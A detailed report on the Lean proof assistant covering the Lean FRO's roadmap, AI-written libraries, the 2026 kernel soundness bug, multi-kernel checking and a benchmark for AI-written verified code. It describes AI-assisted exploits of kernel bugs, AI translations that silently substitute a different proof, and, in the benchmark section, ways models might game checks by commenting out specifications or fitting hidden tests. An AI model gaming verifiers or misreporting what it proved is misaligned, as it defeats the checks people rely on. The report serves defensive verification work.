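Reservoir is a website that lists packages, which are libraries that Lean users have published. The Lean FRO launched it in its first year and connected it to Lake, the tool that builds Lean programs. Sharing prebuilt files, which would let people download a library that another computer had already checked, was harder. The team called this a major task for year 1 and promised to complete it in year 2. In October 2024, however, the Lean FRO removed a Reservoir cache from a release candidate, and the replacement came only in 2025. Reservoir was also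 supposed to show which packages break under which versions of Lean. This information was still incomplete in July 2026, when the page for *hex* (2026), one of the Lean FRO's own projects, had no build data and directed readers to the project's repository instead.

**The standard library** supplies the parts that most programs need, such as text, lists and network connections. The Lean FRO wanted one as comprehensive as Rust's, but with proofs that its parts work. In its year 3 roadmap, it promised a release candidate for version 1.0 in which every fundamental module would be fully specified and verified. Much of the content exists, including verified versions of common data structures, but the Lean FRO still plans to fix long-standing problems in the fundamental modules during year 4.

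This delay matters to anyone thinking of building on Lean, because a change to a basic definition can break proofs that use it. In January 2026, de Moura promised that 2026 would be the last year of significant changes to the language and its standard library, and that changes that break existing code would be rare after that. With the core modules still unsettled in February 2027, the Lean FRO will find that promise hard to keep.

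**The code formatter** would lay out everyone's code in the same style, which makes large shared projects easier to read. It was on the year 1 list. In *Discussion* (Rothgang, 2025), a forum thread about the year 3 plan, Marc Huisinga of the Lean FRO wrote that the formatter would "hopefully be fully functional by the end of year 3". Lean already has a component that turns its internal representation of code back into text, but others in the thread explained that the result often differs from what the programmer wrote. A formatter that relied on it could change people's notation, which would be worse than having no formatter. The formatter is now a goal for year 4.

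**The debugger** would let programmers pause a running program and inspect it. Users had often asked for one, and in the thread Eric Rodriguez regretted that it was missing from the plan again, since printing values was a poor substitute. In 2026 the Lean FRO decided not to build one for now. It explained that AI agents were already very good at isolating bugs and proposing fixes, so its scarce compiler engineers were more useful on other work. This reasoning is sensible, though the Lean FRO gave no measurements to support it. The reasoning also doesn't explain the whole delay, because the debugger was already missing from the plans for years 2 and 3.

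### Shorter plans

The Lean FRO met fewer of its main goals on time in year 3 than in year 2, apparently in part because it took on large unplanned projects. SymM, a framework for verifying big programs, grew out of a hackathon at Google in December 2025. Tau Ceti and Hex, in which AI agents write the code and proofs, followed in July 2026. That summer the developers also had to repair faults in the kernel.

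In August 2026 the Lean FRO replaced its yearly roadmap with a six-month one, explaining that the field was "changing too quickly to commit to a plan a year ahead". The experience of year 3 supports this change, as does the advice from Convergent Research, which also stopped fixing milestones far in advance. However, a six-month plan cannot show how the organization will reach its goal for 2028. Several of the new goals are also so vague that it would be hard to tell whether the team had missed them. For example, the team will judge its new writing and teaching tools by active users and published documents, but it does not say how many of either would count as success.

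### How `grind` and `bv_decide` work

Both are tactics, small programs that search for the steps of a proof. According to the first roadmap, good tactics are hard to build for Lean because many of the Z3 solver's methods do not carry over easily. Z3 and similar solvers work in first-order logic, whereas Lean uses dependent type theory, in which a type can mention a value, as in "a list of exactly *n* numbers".

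De Moura and Kim Morrison wrote `grind` to use similar methods directly in Lean's own logic. The Lean team compares it to a whiteboard on which several programs record their results. Suppose the goal is *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*), and the board already contains *a* ≤ *b* and *b* ≤ *a*. `grind` assumes that the goal is false and looks for a contradiction, which in this case takes two programs. The arithmetic solver derives *a* = *b*. Congruence closure then marks *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*) as equal, since equal inputs give equal outputs, and this contradicts the assumption. Another method, E-matching, looks for known theorems that fit the terms on the board and adds their conclusions. If these methods are not enough, `grind` splits the problem into cases.

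It also has a solver for algebra, which can prove this:

```
example (x y : Int) : x^2*y = 1 → x*y^2 = y → y*x = 1 := by grind
```

In English, this means that if whole numbers *x* and *y* satisfy *x*²*y* = 1 and *xy*² = *y*, then *yx* = 1. Multiplying the first equation by *y* and the second by *x* makes both left sides *x*²*y*², so the right sides are equal and *y* = *xy*. Then *x*²*y* = *x*(*xy*) = *xy* = *y*. Since *x*²*y* = 1, both *y* and *xy* are 1. The solver's method derives from Gröbner bases, a systematic way of finding which multiples of the equations to combine.

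As with other tactics, the kernel checks whatever `grind` produces. By January 2026, Mathlib contained more than 2,800 uses of it.

`bv_decide` handles statements about bitvectors, which are fixed-length strings of ones and zeros common in cryptographic code and hardware designs. For example, the XOR operation compares two bitvectors and puts a 1 wherever their bits differ. One statement about it is that XORing a 64-bit number *x* with another, *y*, and then with *y* again gives back *x*. Testing every pair would take 2^128 checks. `bv_decide` instead assumes that some pair breaks the rule and rewrites this assumption as a formula with one true-or-false variable for each of the 128 input bits.

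It then calls CaDiCaL, a SAT solver, to search for values that make the formula true. If there are none, no pair breaks the rule, and CaDiCaL writes out a step-by-step refutation. A checker written in Lean, which the developers have proved correct, goes through every step and would reject a faulty refutation, so nobody has to trust CaDiCaL. However, the first version ran the checker as compiled code to save time, so its proofs relied on Lean's compiler as well as the kernel.

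De Moura reported in January 2026 that `bv_decide` solved 96% of the bitvector problems in SMT-LIB, a standard collection. Bitwuzla, the best solver, solved 99%. `bv_decide` therefore gives users results they can check while solving nearly as many problems. The version 4.34 notes in *The Lean Language Reference* describe a change that makes `bv_decide` up to six times faster and lets people use it inside `grind`'s interactive mode.

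### Why an AI prover needs good tactics

In the Lean team's June talk, Ullrich raised an objection: "I thought AI would prove all theorems for us now." He answered that tactics are like moves in a game, and a player with more powerful moves needs fewer of them to win.

If a model chose a correct next step 95% of the time and one wrong step ruined the attempt, it would complete a 20-step proof in about 36% of attempts. That figure would rise to about 77% if `grind` could prove the routine parts and leave only 5 steps for the model to find. Real models do better than this at long proofs because they can recover from mistakes, though each recovery takes time. Ullrich added that short proofs make better training data, so better tactics should also lead to better models.

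Ullrich gave no measurements of the effect, but there is some evidence of demand. The Lean FRO wrote in its year 4 plan that AI-generated proofs were becoming a major source of `grind` and `bv_decide` use. It plans to make both tactics fail quickly on goals they can't prove and explain why they failed. This should help agents more than people, because an agent may call a tactic thousands of times and can rely only on the tactic's output.

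For large programs, the steps also have to run fast enough. Andres Erbsen, a verification specialist at Google, reduced the problem to a toy program. It reads a number *b*, copies it into *a*, and then repeats two instructions: double *a*, then subtract *b*. Each repetition leaves *a* equal to *b*, so a person can easily see that the final value is right. Yet with Lean's usual tactic framework, proof time grew faster than the length of the program, which would have made it impractical to verify a real program with thousands of instructions.

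SymM avoids much of the repeated work, for example by reusing earlier simplifications when it moves to the next instruction. On Erbsen's test, its running time grew in proportion to the program's length, up to 1,000 repetitions. An intern at the Lean FRO also moved Velvet, the Dafny-style verifier built in Lean, onto SymM. Velvet had been about three times slower than Dafny, but in preliminary results the new version was faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks. That is impressive for a tool that also produces proofs for the kernel to check, although 27 benchmarks aren't enough to tell how it would do on a program as large as Signal.

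### Designing Lean for AI agents

De Moura became convinced in early 2026 that Lean should suit AI agents as well as people. He had ten Claude agents split the work of building a small verified programming language over a weekend. He told a meeting in Paris that they wrote about 7,400 lines and 52 theorems, and proved five compiler optimizations correct, without him touching the code.

The feedback surprised de Moura most. According to his *Lean for AI, AI for Lean*, the agents reported Lean's faults more precisely than human users did. A person might complain that something didn't work, whereas an agent would explain which tactic had failed on which pattern, and why. An agent called Adam wrote a report on `grind` that was "better than most human post-mortems". This is one developer's impression of one weekend, but it fits with the decision to abandon the debugger and work on tools for agents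 instead.

The Lean FRO's main tool for agents is lean-beam, which lets them interact with Lean. It was available as a preview when the FRO published its year 4 plan. The team wants to make it stable and include it with every copy of Lean by February 2027, because customers asked for agent tools that are available everywhere. The engineers still have to work out how to combine it with a feature that saves Lean's progress to disk and resumes from there.

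### Tau Ceti: mathematics by AI

Tau Ceti is a library of formal mathematics written entirely by AI models. The Lean FRO is developing it with the Mathlib Initiative, a separate organization that supports Mathlib. Mathematicians write roadmaps of the definitions and theorems the library needs. Agents pick items from the roadmaps, write the Lean code and submit it. Other AI models review each submission against published rules and can approve it, request changes or block it. People may report problems, but agents make the repairs.

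The kernel checks the proofs, so reviewers concentrate on what it can't check, above all the definitions, which function much like specifications in software. Under the rules, reviewers look for definitions that miss the intended idea, theorems that are true only because their conditions can never hold, and difficulties that an author has moved elsewhere instead of solving. Tau Ceti's founders concede that AI-written definitions can't be trusted at first. They hope that errors will surface as agents use the definitions to prove more theorems, much as mathematicians gain confidence in a result by using it. That seems reasonable for central definitions, but an obscure one that nobody builds on might stay wrong for years.

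Unlike a proof checker, an AI reviewer can be fooled or make the same mistake as the author. The founders have built prototypes for comparing reviews, with both human and AI judges, to find out which models and rules work best. Such comparisons could be useful outside mathematics too, because people who verify software have the same problem with specifications. In its year 4 plan, the Lean FRO lists partial differential equations among the current subjects but gives no figures for the library's size or for how many errors the reviewers miss.

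Money limits the experiment. Contributors pay for the AI that writes their code, and the founders say they "don't really have a budget" even for the initial reviews. They have built a system to review every submission automatically, but it is switched off, so people start the reviews by hand, sometimes using their own AI subscriptions. The founders want the largest contributors to eventually pay for the reviews. They also worry that mathematicians without money for AI will be shut out, and say they don't know what to do about it.

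Tau Ceti will not submit its work to Mathlib, whose human authors put more effort into making mathematics clear and general. Mathlib's contributors may take and improve any of Tau Ceti's work. Students who are formalizing a topic can ask the project to avoid it, and the founders promise to delete material if necessary.

### Hex: verified algebra software by AI

Hex is closer to ordinary software. It is a collection of libraries for exact calculations in algebra, such as factoring polynomials or finding the roots of an equation. People write the specifications, and AI agents write the programs and the proofs. This is vericoding as Bursuc and colleagues defined it, but applied to connected libraries that others are meant to use.

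One of Hex's programs calculates the determinant of a matrix, a number that shows, among other things, whether a set of linear equations has exactly one solution. The program works with whole numbers and never uses fractions, which avoids rounding errors. Mathlib already defines the determinant, but mathematicians chose that definition for writing proofs, and it would be very slow to calculate with. Hex therefore has one library that contains the fast program and another that proves its answers agree with Mathlib's definition.

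That arrangement solves part of the specification problem. People have proved many theorems about Mathlib's definition, so it is unlikely to be obviously wrong. It also existed before Hex, so the agents could not have weakened it to make their work easier. But Hex's developers keep the overall specification in a text document, and someone still has to confirm that the theorems the agents prove match it.

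In early July 2026, Hex had 7 components, most of them about matrices. By late November it had 35, including one that checks whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. Twenty-seven of the 35 have a companion library that connects them to Mathlib. The developers work on all of these libraries in one place and build them together, so they find out immediately if an agent's change to one breaks another.

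Researchers had already verified some of the algorithms in Hex, including two in the proof assistant Isabelle. *A Verified Implementation of the Berlekamp–Zassenhaus Factorization Algorithm* (Divasón, Joosten and colleagues, 2019) covers a standard way of factoring polynomials. *Formalizing LLL Basis Reduction and LLL Factorization in Isabelle/HOL* (2020) covers LLL, a method for finding short vectors in a grid of points, which is useful for breaking some kinds of encryption. Hex is new in that AI agents wrote the programs and proofs, and produced so many in under five months.

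The Lean FRO describes the results as "already competitive with the unverified state of the art" but gives no timings in the roadmap. The Isabelle work on LLL shows why timings would be useful. Its developers verified the whole algorithm, and they also tried letting a fast, unverified program find the answer and then checking it with a verified checker. The second approach was ten times faster and beat the commercial program Mathematica. If Hex's fully verified version of LLL can match that speed, AI agents will have removed one of the main reasons for leaving such software unverified.

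## The 2026 Lean kernel bug and what a checked proof guarantees

The Lean FRO can let AI agents write Tau Ceti and Hex because Lean's kernel is supposed to reject every invalid proof, whatever its origin. In July 2026, the kernel accepted an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The proof exploited a soundness bug, a fault that lets a kernel accept a proof of something false. Lean's developers recorded the bug as issue #14576.

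The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found an exception. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a purported disproof in Lean, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry` and depended on no listed assumptions. Nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, accepted it too.

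Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to the kernel and reduced it to a small proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof. Anything follows from `False`, including 0 = 1. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) dates the corrected version to the same day.

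### What the kernel failed to check

The fault was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. A programmer defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its values. A tree, for example, could be a label and a list of smaller trees. This type is nested because its definition uses "tree" inside "list". The kernel processes it by generating an auxiliary type, in effect a separate list type that holds only trees.

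Some types also take a phantom parameter, which appears in the type's name but not in its contents. The kernel dropped phantom parameters when it generated the auxiliary type and never checked them, so an attacker could put a meaningless expression there. Kumar's proof used one that reads a field from a value as if the value belonged to a different type. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) explains that the exploit also needed two expressions with the same hash, a short number that Lean uses to recognize expressions quickly. Brossard used a meaningless expression and matching hashes to build a demonstration that proves 0 = 1.

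Nobody was likely to trigger the bug by accident. The part of Lean that reads ordinary source code catches the bad expression, so the exploit needs a metaprogram, which runs inside Lean and can send definitions straight to the kernel. But AI models can write metaprograms, and so can the author of any package that a project imports. De Moura called proposals to restrict metaprogramming misguided, because an attacker could also alter Lean's compiled files or its memory, and the kernel has to reject bad definitions on its own.

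VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every version of Lean 4 before 4.32.2 as affected. This implies that the flaw had been in Lean 4 from the start, although neither VulnCheck nor de Moura says when the faulty code was introduced. Brossard advised anyone using Lean for security-critical work to recheck existing proofs with a repaired kernel. The advisory also incorrectly stated on 2 August that no stable release contained the fix, when version 4.32.2 had been out for five days. It criticized Lean, with more justification, for having no published security policy and no private channel for reporting vulnerabilities.

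### Why a second kernel accepted the proof

Nanoda had a different bug. It checked the expression that the official kernel skipped, but an older version did not confirm that the expression named the right type. Jeremy Chen had reported the bug, and a corrected version was available a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's proof passed the older version. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

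Another kernel, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, had the same bug because Carneiro had ported this part of its code from the official kernel. Carneiro is also proving lean4lean correct, but the proof had not yet reached inductive types. De Moura thinks finishing it would have exposed the bug.

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, was harsher about Lean's practice of storing complete proofs so that other programs can recheck them. Isabelle doesn't need to keep proofs, because only its kernel can create theorems. Paulson's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) compares stored proofs to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere but can't start when the first car breaks down. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel.

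Evidence against this appeared within two days. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI model specialized in cybersecurity to look for more faults in Lean's kernel. It found several, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. But in later release notes, the Lean FRO describes another bogus proof that both the official kernel and nanoda accepted, though it believes lean4lean would have rejected it. A second kernel therefore helps a good deal, and a third helps more if its author did not copy the official one.

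AI has made this more urgent. A week before the Collatz bug became known, Patrick Hulin found a different soundness bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Brossard quotes de Moura as warning that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

Bugs outside the kernel can also make Lean accept an invalid proof. In September, the security company Trail of Bits showed Lean marking a nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces the error to Lean's low-level function for extracting pieces of text. Every stable version up to 4.33.1 had the bug, which the company found while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

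### The repairs: more kernels and `lake check`

The Lean FRO made the first repairs quickly. It added the exploit to the Kernel Arena, a public site that runs difficult and deliberately bad proofs through many kernels. It also made the official kernel check more of its own assumptions and made nanoda run by default on the website version of comparator, the tool that confirms whether a proof establishes a given statement.

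The larger change was to make rechecking easy. In its year 4 roadmap, the Lean FRO wrote that external checking should be routine for every user, "not an expert-only activity". It promised a command, `lake check`, that would export a project's proofs and run them through the kernel again. In October, de Moura (2026) reported in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that version 4.35.0 included the command. It runs in a sandbox, which limits what a malicious file can do to the computer.

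With the option `--paranoid`, the command also runs four other kernels, along with a version of the official kernel built to stop if its memory becomes corrupted. Two of the four are nanoda and lean4lean. The others, con-leche and con-ron, are new:

- **Con-leche** is written in Lean and comes with a proof that it is consistent, meaning that everything it accepts holds in a model built from set theory. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.
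- **Con-ron** is a translation of con-leche into Rust. Con-leche could still go wrong if Lean's compiler or runtime has a bug, and con-ron doesn't depend on either. Breitner used AI to make the translation and Aeneas to prove that it follows con-leche's algorithm.

The consistency proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking algorithm, the kind of mistake behind issue #14576. The proof is slightly circular, because the official kernel checked it, and it assumes that set theory is consistent. Still, a false theorem now gets past `--paranoid` only if several programs written in different languages all accept it, and at least one of them has no known logical flaw that would let it through.

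The Lean FRO has also promised a mode in which the ordinary build command skips the kernel. Users would then have to run `lake check` to know that their proofs are valid, which should stop them from mistaking a successful build for a full check.

### Getting 2 + 2 = 5 past every kernel

Even a perfect kernel would accept this:

```
local instance timesAsPlus : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem misleading : 1 + 0 = 0 := rfl
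```

The first line makes the plus sign mean multiplication. The theorem is then true, since 1 times 0 is 0, and the kernel is right to accept it. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) uses this trick to criticize Lean's official tools for not catching it. The build succeeds, and Lean displays the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. Listing the axioms, the assumptions a theorem takes for granted, doesn't reveal the trick either, because none of them are suspicious.

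A hidden axiom is easier to catch:

```
axiom shortcut : 2 + 2 = 5
theorem cheat : 2 + 2 = 5 := shortcut
#print axioms cheat
```

Here the author assumes the result. The kernel accepts the file because an author may assume anything, but the last line makes Lean list `shortcut` among the axioms used. Most mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard axioms, `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`, so any other name on the list needs an explanation.

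In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny ran six such tricks through the official kernel and nanoda. All six files built successfully.

| Trick | Official kernel, run again | Nanoda, standard axioms only | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the result as an axiom | Accepts | Refuses | List of axioms |
| Leave a `sorry` in the proof | Accepts | Refuses | List of axioms, build warning |
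| Change the meaning of the plus sign | Accepts | Accepts | Reading the definitions |
| Use a number system with only one number | Accepts | Accepts | Reading the statement |
| Define "prime" so that 1 is prime | Accepts | Accepts | Reading the definition |
| Switch off the kernel's check | Rejects | Fails | Running a kernel again |

The false definition of "prime" is the most realistic of these. It omits the condition that a prime must be at least 2, which is an easy mistake for a person or a model to make.

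Comparator catches some tricks that a kernel can't. According to its Reservoir page, a user gives it a challenge file that states the theorem, a solution file and a list of the axioms the proof may use. If a trusted person wrote the challenge with an ordinary plus sign, comparator would reject a solution that proves a statement about multiplication instead. But if the challenge file defines "prime" wrongly, comparator will confirm a proof of the wrong theorem.

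Comparator also relies on the kernels it runs. Hulin's bug did not affect it, because that exploit had to run in the same process as the kernel. Issue #14576 did affect it, according to the 4.32.2 release notes.

### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, turned these precautions into a short procedure in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Before anyone relies on Lean code, especially code written by AI, he wants four things checked: whether the Lean statement matches the statement in ordinary language, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in the official kernel.

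Answering the first question requires a reader who knows both Lean and the subject. Buzzard gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ. This statement compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

An expert would spot that at once. Other statements are much harder to read. The AI company Axiom announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. To know what Axiom proved, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions in Tau Ceti. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional "sporadic" groups.

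Buzzard considers the existence of the proof to be the best evidence that the definitions are right. This is reasonable for some errors, such as accidentally excluding a group from the list, which would make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. But a definition that was too loose would make the theorem easier to prove, and if it covered every simple group, the result would be trivial.

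Compiling the largest projects can require substantial hardware. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer quickly ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for anything until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

For the third question, people can use comparator and the list of axioms, and for the fourth they can run other kernels. Artificial Wasteland, a website written by an AI model, applied all four questions to 26 Lean files of its own. The site's *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accepted every file in its current form, though two of the originals no longer compiled under the latest version of Lean. The most common problem was with the first question, as 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. AI agents did the comparing,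 so they may have missed others, but the result fits the pattern in Sonny's table, where mistakes collect in the parts that no kernel checks.

The site also reports that the list of axioms `lake check` prints can mislead. The list covers everything in the export, including Lean's own basic library, so it shows all three standard axioms even for a theorem that uses none. Anyone who wants to know what a particular theorem assumes still has to query that theorem's axioms separately.

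### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Buzzard wrote the post because OpenAI had released 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October. He estimated that about 45% came with Lean code, although his post also gives a count of 290 results with code, which would be 40%. Some readers concluded that these papers must be correct. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

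For about 38 of the 290 results, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper announces a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. Buzzard thinks the corollary is impressive in itself and suspects that OpenAI published before all of the Lean work was finished.

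Buzzard wrote on 12 November that many of the remaining papers had not yet been through all four tests. Buzzard had no reason to expect failures, and other people can run the tests. The code for the Lech paper is in a folder of comparator challenges, which suggests that OpenAI had prepared at least some of the results for the third test. Until someone has compared each Lean statement with its paper, though, a reader can conclude very little about a paper's main claim from the fact that it comes with Lean code.

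Even if the Lean statement matches the theorem in the paper, that does not validate the written proof. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's announced proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the prose proof. An AI model translating a faulty argument into Lean can replace it with one that works, without any notice, because the model is judged only on whether Lean accepts the result. If the Lean statement is right, the theorem is true even when the two proofs differ, but a mathematician who studies the paper to learn *why* it is true may be reading an argument that nobody has checked.

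Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This worst-case result doesn't show how often AI models mistranslate ordinary papers. The examples in their paper are better evidence of that.

The Lean FRO addresses this confusion with Palomar, a public registry of verified results. Palomar records each claim from a fixed version of its source files, so that nobody can change the code afterwards, and checks the proof with Lean. It then publishes the exact statement, the libraries it depends on, and reviewers' comments. From such an entry, a reader could see immediately that the code for the Lech paper proves a corollary. The Lean FRO plans to expand the registry and take more submissions from the public by February 2027. Its value will depend on the reviewers, since someone still has to judge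 whether each statement means what its author claims.

### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis received all the checks that most of OpenAI's papers still lacked. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026 as a Lean library of 17 million lines. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Alpöge works at Anthropic and found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. A day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct and answered Buzzard's questions one by one.

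The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was unusually easy to check. Mathlib already contained it, and experts had vetted it before Alpöge's proof existed. It requires every zero of the zeta function to have real part ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also excludes the point 1, where the function has no ordinary value. A specialist can read this in a minute, whereas stating the classification of finite simple groups needs thousands of lines of new definitions.

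Compiling the proof took a large machine, but dozens of people managed it and obtained the same exported proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a detailed log. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors. Sutherland also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one. This matters because altering Mathlib could change the meaning of the hypothesis without changing the line that states it.

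Volunteers wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib to test whether the proof matches the intended statement. Using this file, comparator and a similar feature of con-leche independently confirmed that the statement of Alpöge's theorem is exactly Mathlib's. The proof uses only the three standard axioms.

All the kernels eventually accepted the proof. Nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 threads, while con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. Lean4lean reached its step limit on five files and passed them once Sutherland raised the limit. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 gave no verdict because they did not support one of the types in the proof. A newer version of con-leche supports it, and the communities list con-ron among the checkers used for the certification.

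Running many kernels was worthwhile because Alpöge's library uses Lean 4.33.1, which still has the text-handling bug that Trail of Bits exploited. Bailey's nanoda is written in Rust and worked from an exported copy of the proof, so neither that bug nor malicious code in the library could have affected its result. Variety also matters because Claude found the proof, wrote the checker con-leche and, through the programming tool Claude Code, helped Sutherland run the checks. Nanoda and the official kernel provide evidence that doesn't depend on Claude having written a sound checker. Being able to recheck the result is also a reply to Paulson's complaint about stored proofs, because none of these programs could have done so if Lean had discarded the proof.

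The exported proof takes up 62 gigabytes, however, and Sutherland recommends about 100 gigabytes of memory to check it. A project on the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, a theorem in information theory, already exceeds 50 million lines, and de Moura has seen proposals for libraries of more than a billion. He concedes that external checking in its current form won't work at that size. The Lean FRO is developing a more compact export format and a way to recheck only the parts of a library that have changed.

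## The Beneficial AI Foundation and its benchmark for AI-written verified code

The Beneficial AI Foundation (BAIF) has tried to measure how often AI models succeed in writing proofs about programs. Lean's kernel can check an AI-written proof, but it can't measure this success rate. Max Tegmark founded BAIF with Meia Chita-Tegmark, who has a background in psychology and studies how people interact with robots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Meia Chita-Tegmark* page. BAIF's job advertisement *Full-Stack Engineer* gives the foundation's aim as keeping AI "beneficial for generations to come".

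BAIF began by funding other people's work. Grantable, a website that compiles tax filings, lists two BAIF grants in 2024, totaling $360,000. BAIF also runs fellowships for doctoral students working on existential risk from AI with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. By May 2025 BAIF was hiring its own engineers. Singh (2025), in *Lean + AI Safety at the Beneficial AI Foundation*, invited Lean users to work on formal verification with Tegmark. Another advertisement, the Beneficial AI Foundation's *Software Engineer*, was for programmers to develop Verus with Bryan Parno of the Verus team and build a tool that exports Verus's verification conditions to Lean.

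Helia (2026), in *AI Safety Research Scientist*, describes BAIF's core idea as deploying verified code instead of neural networks, as the manifesto proposed. In defense of this idea, Tegmark conjectures in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that the share of its knowledge a mind can write down as code keeps growing with intelligence, since a cat can write down none and a person can write down a modest share. BAIF's benchmark doesn't test that conjecture, because every task comes with a specification.

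### Where the 12,504 specifications came from

Bursuc and colleagues, most of them at BAIF and the rest at MIT, released the vericoding benchmark in September 2025. It contains 7,141 specifications in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. Of the total, 6,174 are new.

The largest source is FVAPPS, an existing collection of 4,715 Lean specifications for programming puzzles. Other tasks began as programs that people had already verified. The team deleted the code and proofs and kept the specifications. It also used ordinary programming problems and the documentation of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. Neither source had formal specifications, so language models wrote them. The team also wrote its own Dafny versions of 13 functions for arithmetic on very large numbers, which cryptography depends on, and turned them into 62 tasks called BigNum by varying which helper functions it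 supplied.

To get the same problem in several languages, the team had a model translate the specifications. The verifier for the new language checked each translation, and the model used any error messages to revise it. A verifier will accept a translation that replaces a difficult requirement with "true", so a language model also compared each translation with the original specification. The team then discarded specifications that didn't compile or failed other checks. That left 10,868 tasks for the experiments: 6,368 in Lean, 2,334 in Dafny and 2,166 in Verus. The team also published the discarded specifications, because repairing them is a useful task in itself.

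Those 10,868 tasks represent only about 6,400 different problems, since many appear in all three languages. An automated comparison also flagged 42% of the Dafny tasks from one source and 98% of the BigNum tasks as near-duplicates, though the team had deliberately made the BigNum tasks alike. The benchmark is still far larger than earlier ones for verified programming.

### One task: adding binary numbers

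In one BigNum task, the model has to add two numbers written in binary with the lowest digit first, so that the list 0, 1, 1 stands for 6. Slightly simplified, the Lean version looks like this:

```
def Bits (x : List Nat) : Prop := ∀ b ∈ x, b = 0 ∨ b = 1

def value : List Nat → Nat
  | [] => 0
  | b :: rest => b + 2 * value rest

def add (x y : List Nat) : List Nat := sorry

theorem add_correct (x y : List Nat) (hx : Bits x) (hy : Bits y) :
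    Bits (add x y) ∧ value (add x y) = value x + value y := sorry
```

`Bits` means that every item in the list is 0 or 1, and `value` converts a list into the number it stands for. The model must replace the first `sorry` with a program and the second with a proof. It can add helper functions and lemmas in a separate gap. It gets no description in English, and it may change its program between attempts if another version is easier to prove correct.

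The obvious program works like addition on paper. At each position it adds the two digits and the carry to get a total *s*, writes down *s* mod 2, and carries ⌊*s*/2⌋. A model that tries to prove the theorem directly by induction will get stuck, because the remaining digits come with a carry, which isn't in the theorem. It needs to prove a more general lemma, that adding *x* and *y* with an initial carry *c* gives a list whose value is value(*x*) + value(*y*) + *c*.

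Suppose the lemma holds for the remaining digits, *x*′ and *y*′. The whole result then has the value

(*s* mod 2) + 2(value(*x*′) + value(*y*′) + ⌊*s*/2⌋) = *s* + 2(value(*x*′) + value(*y*′)),

because (*s* mod 2) + 2⌊*s*/2⌋ = *s*. Since *s* is the sum of the two lowest digits and *c*, the right-hand side equals value(*x*) + value(*y*) + *c*, as required. Setting *c* to 0 gives the original theorem. The model also has to handle lists of different lengths.

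Lean allows an easier solution because `value` is an ordinary function there. The program could convert both lists to numbers, add them with Lean's built-in addition and convert the answer back. In the Dafny and Verus versions, the program can't call `value` because it is a "ghost" function, which only specifications and proofs may use.

A script looks for cheats, and the file format also makes cheating harder. The model returns only the text for the gaps, so it can't rewrite the theorem. Bursuc and colleagues worried that a model might open a comment in one gap and close it in a later one, commenting out the specification in between. No model did this. When tasks came with unit tests, the team hid the tests from the models, because a model that saw them could have written a program that did little more than pass them.

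### What nine models could do in 2025

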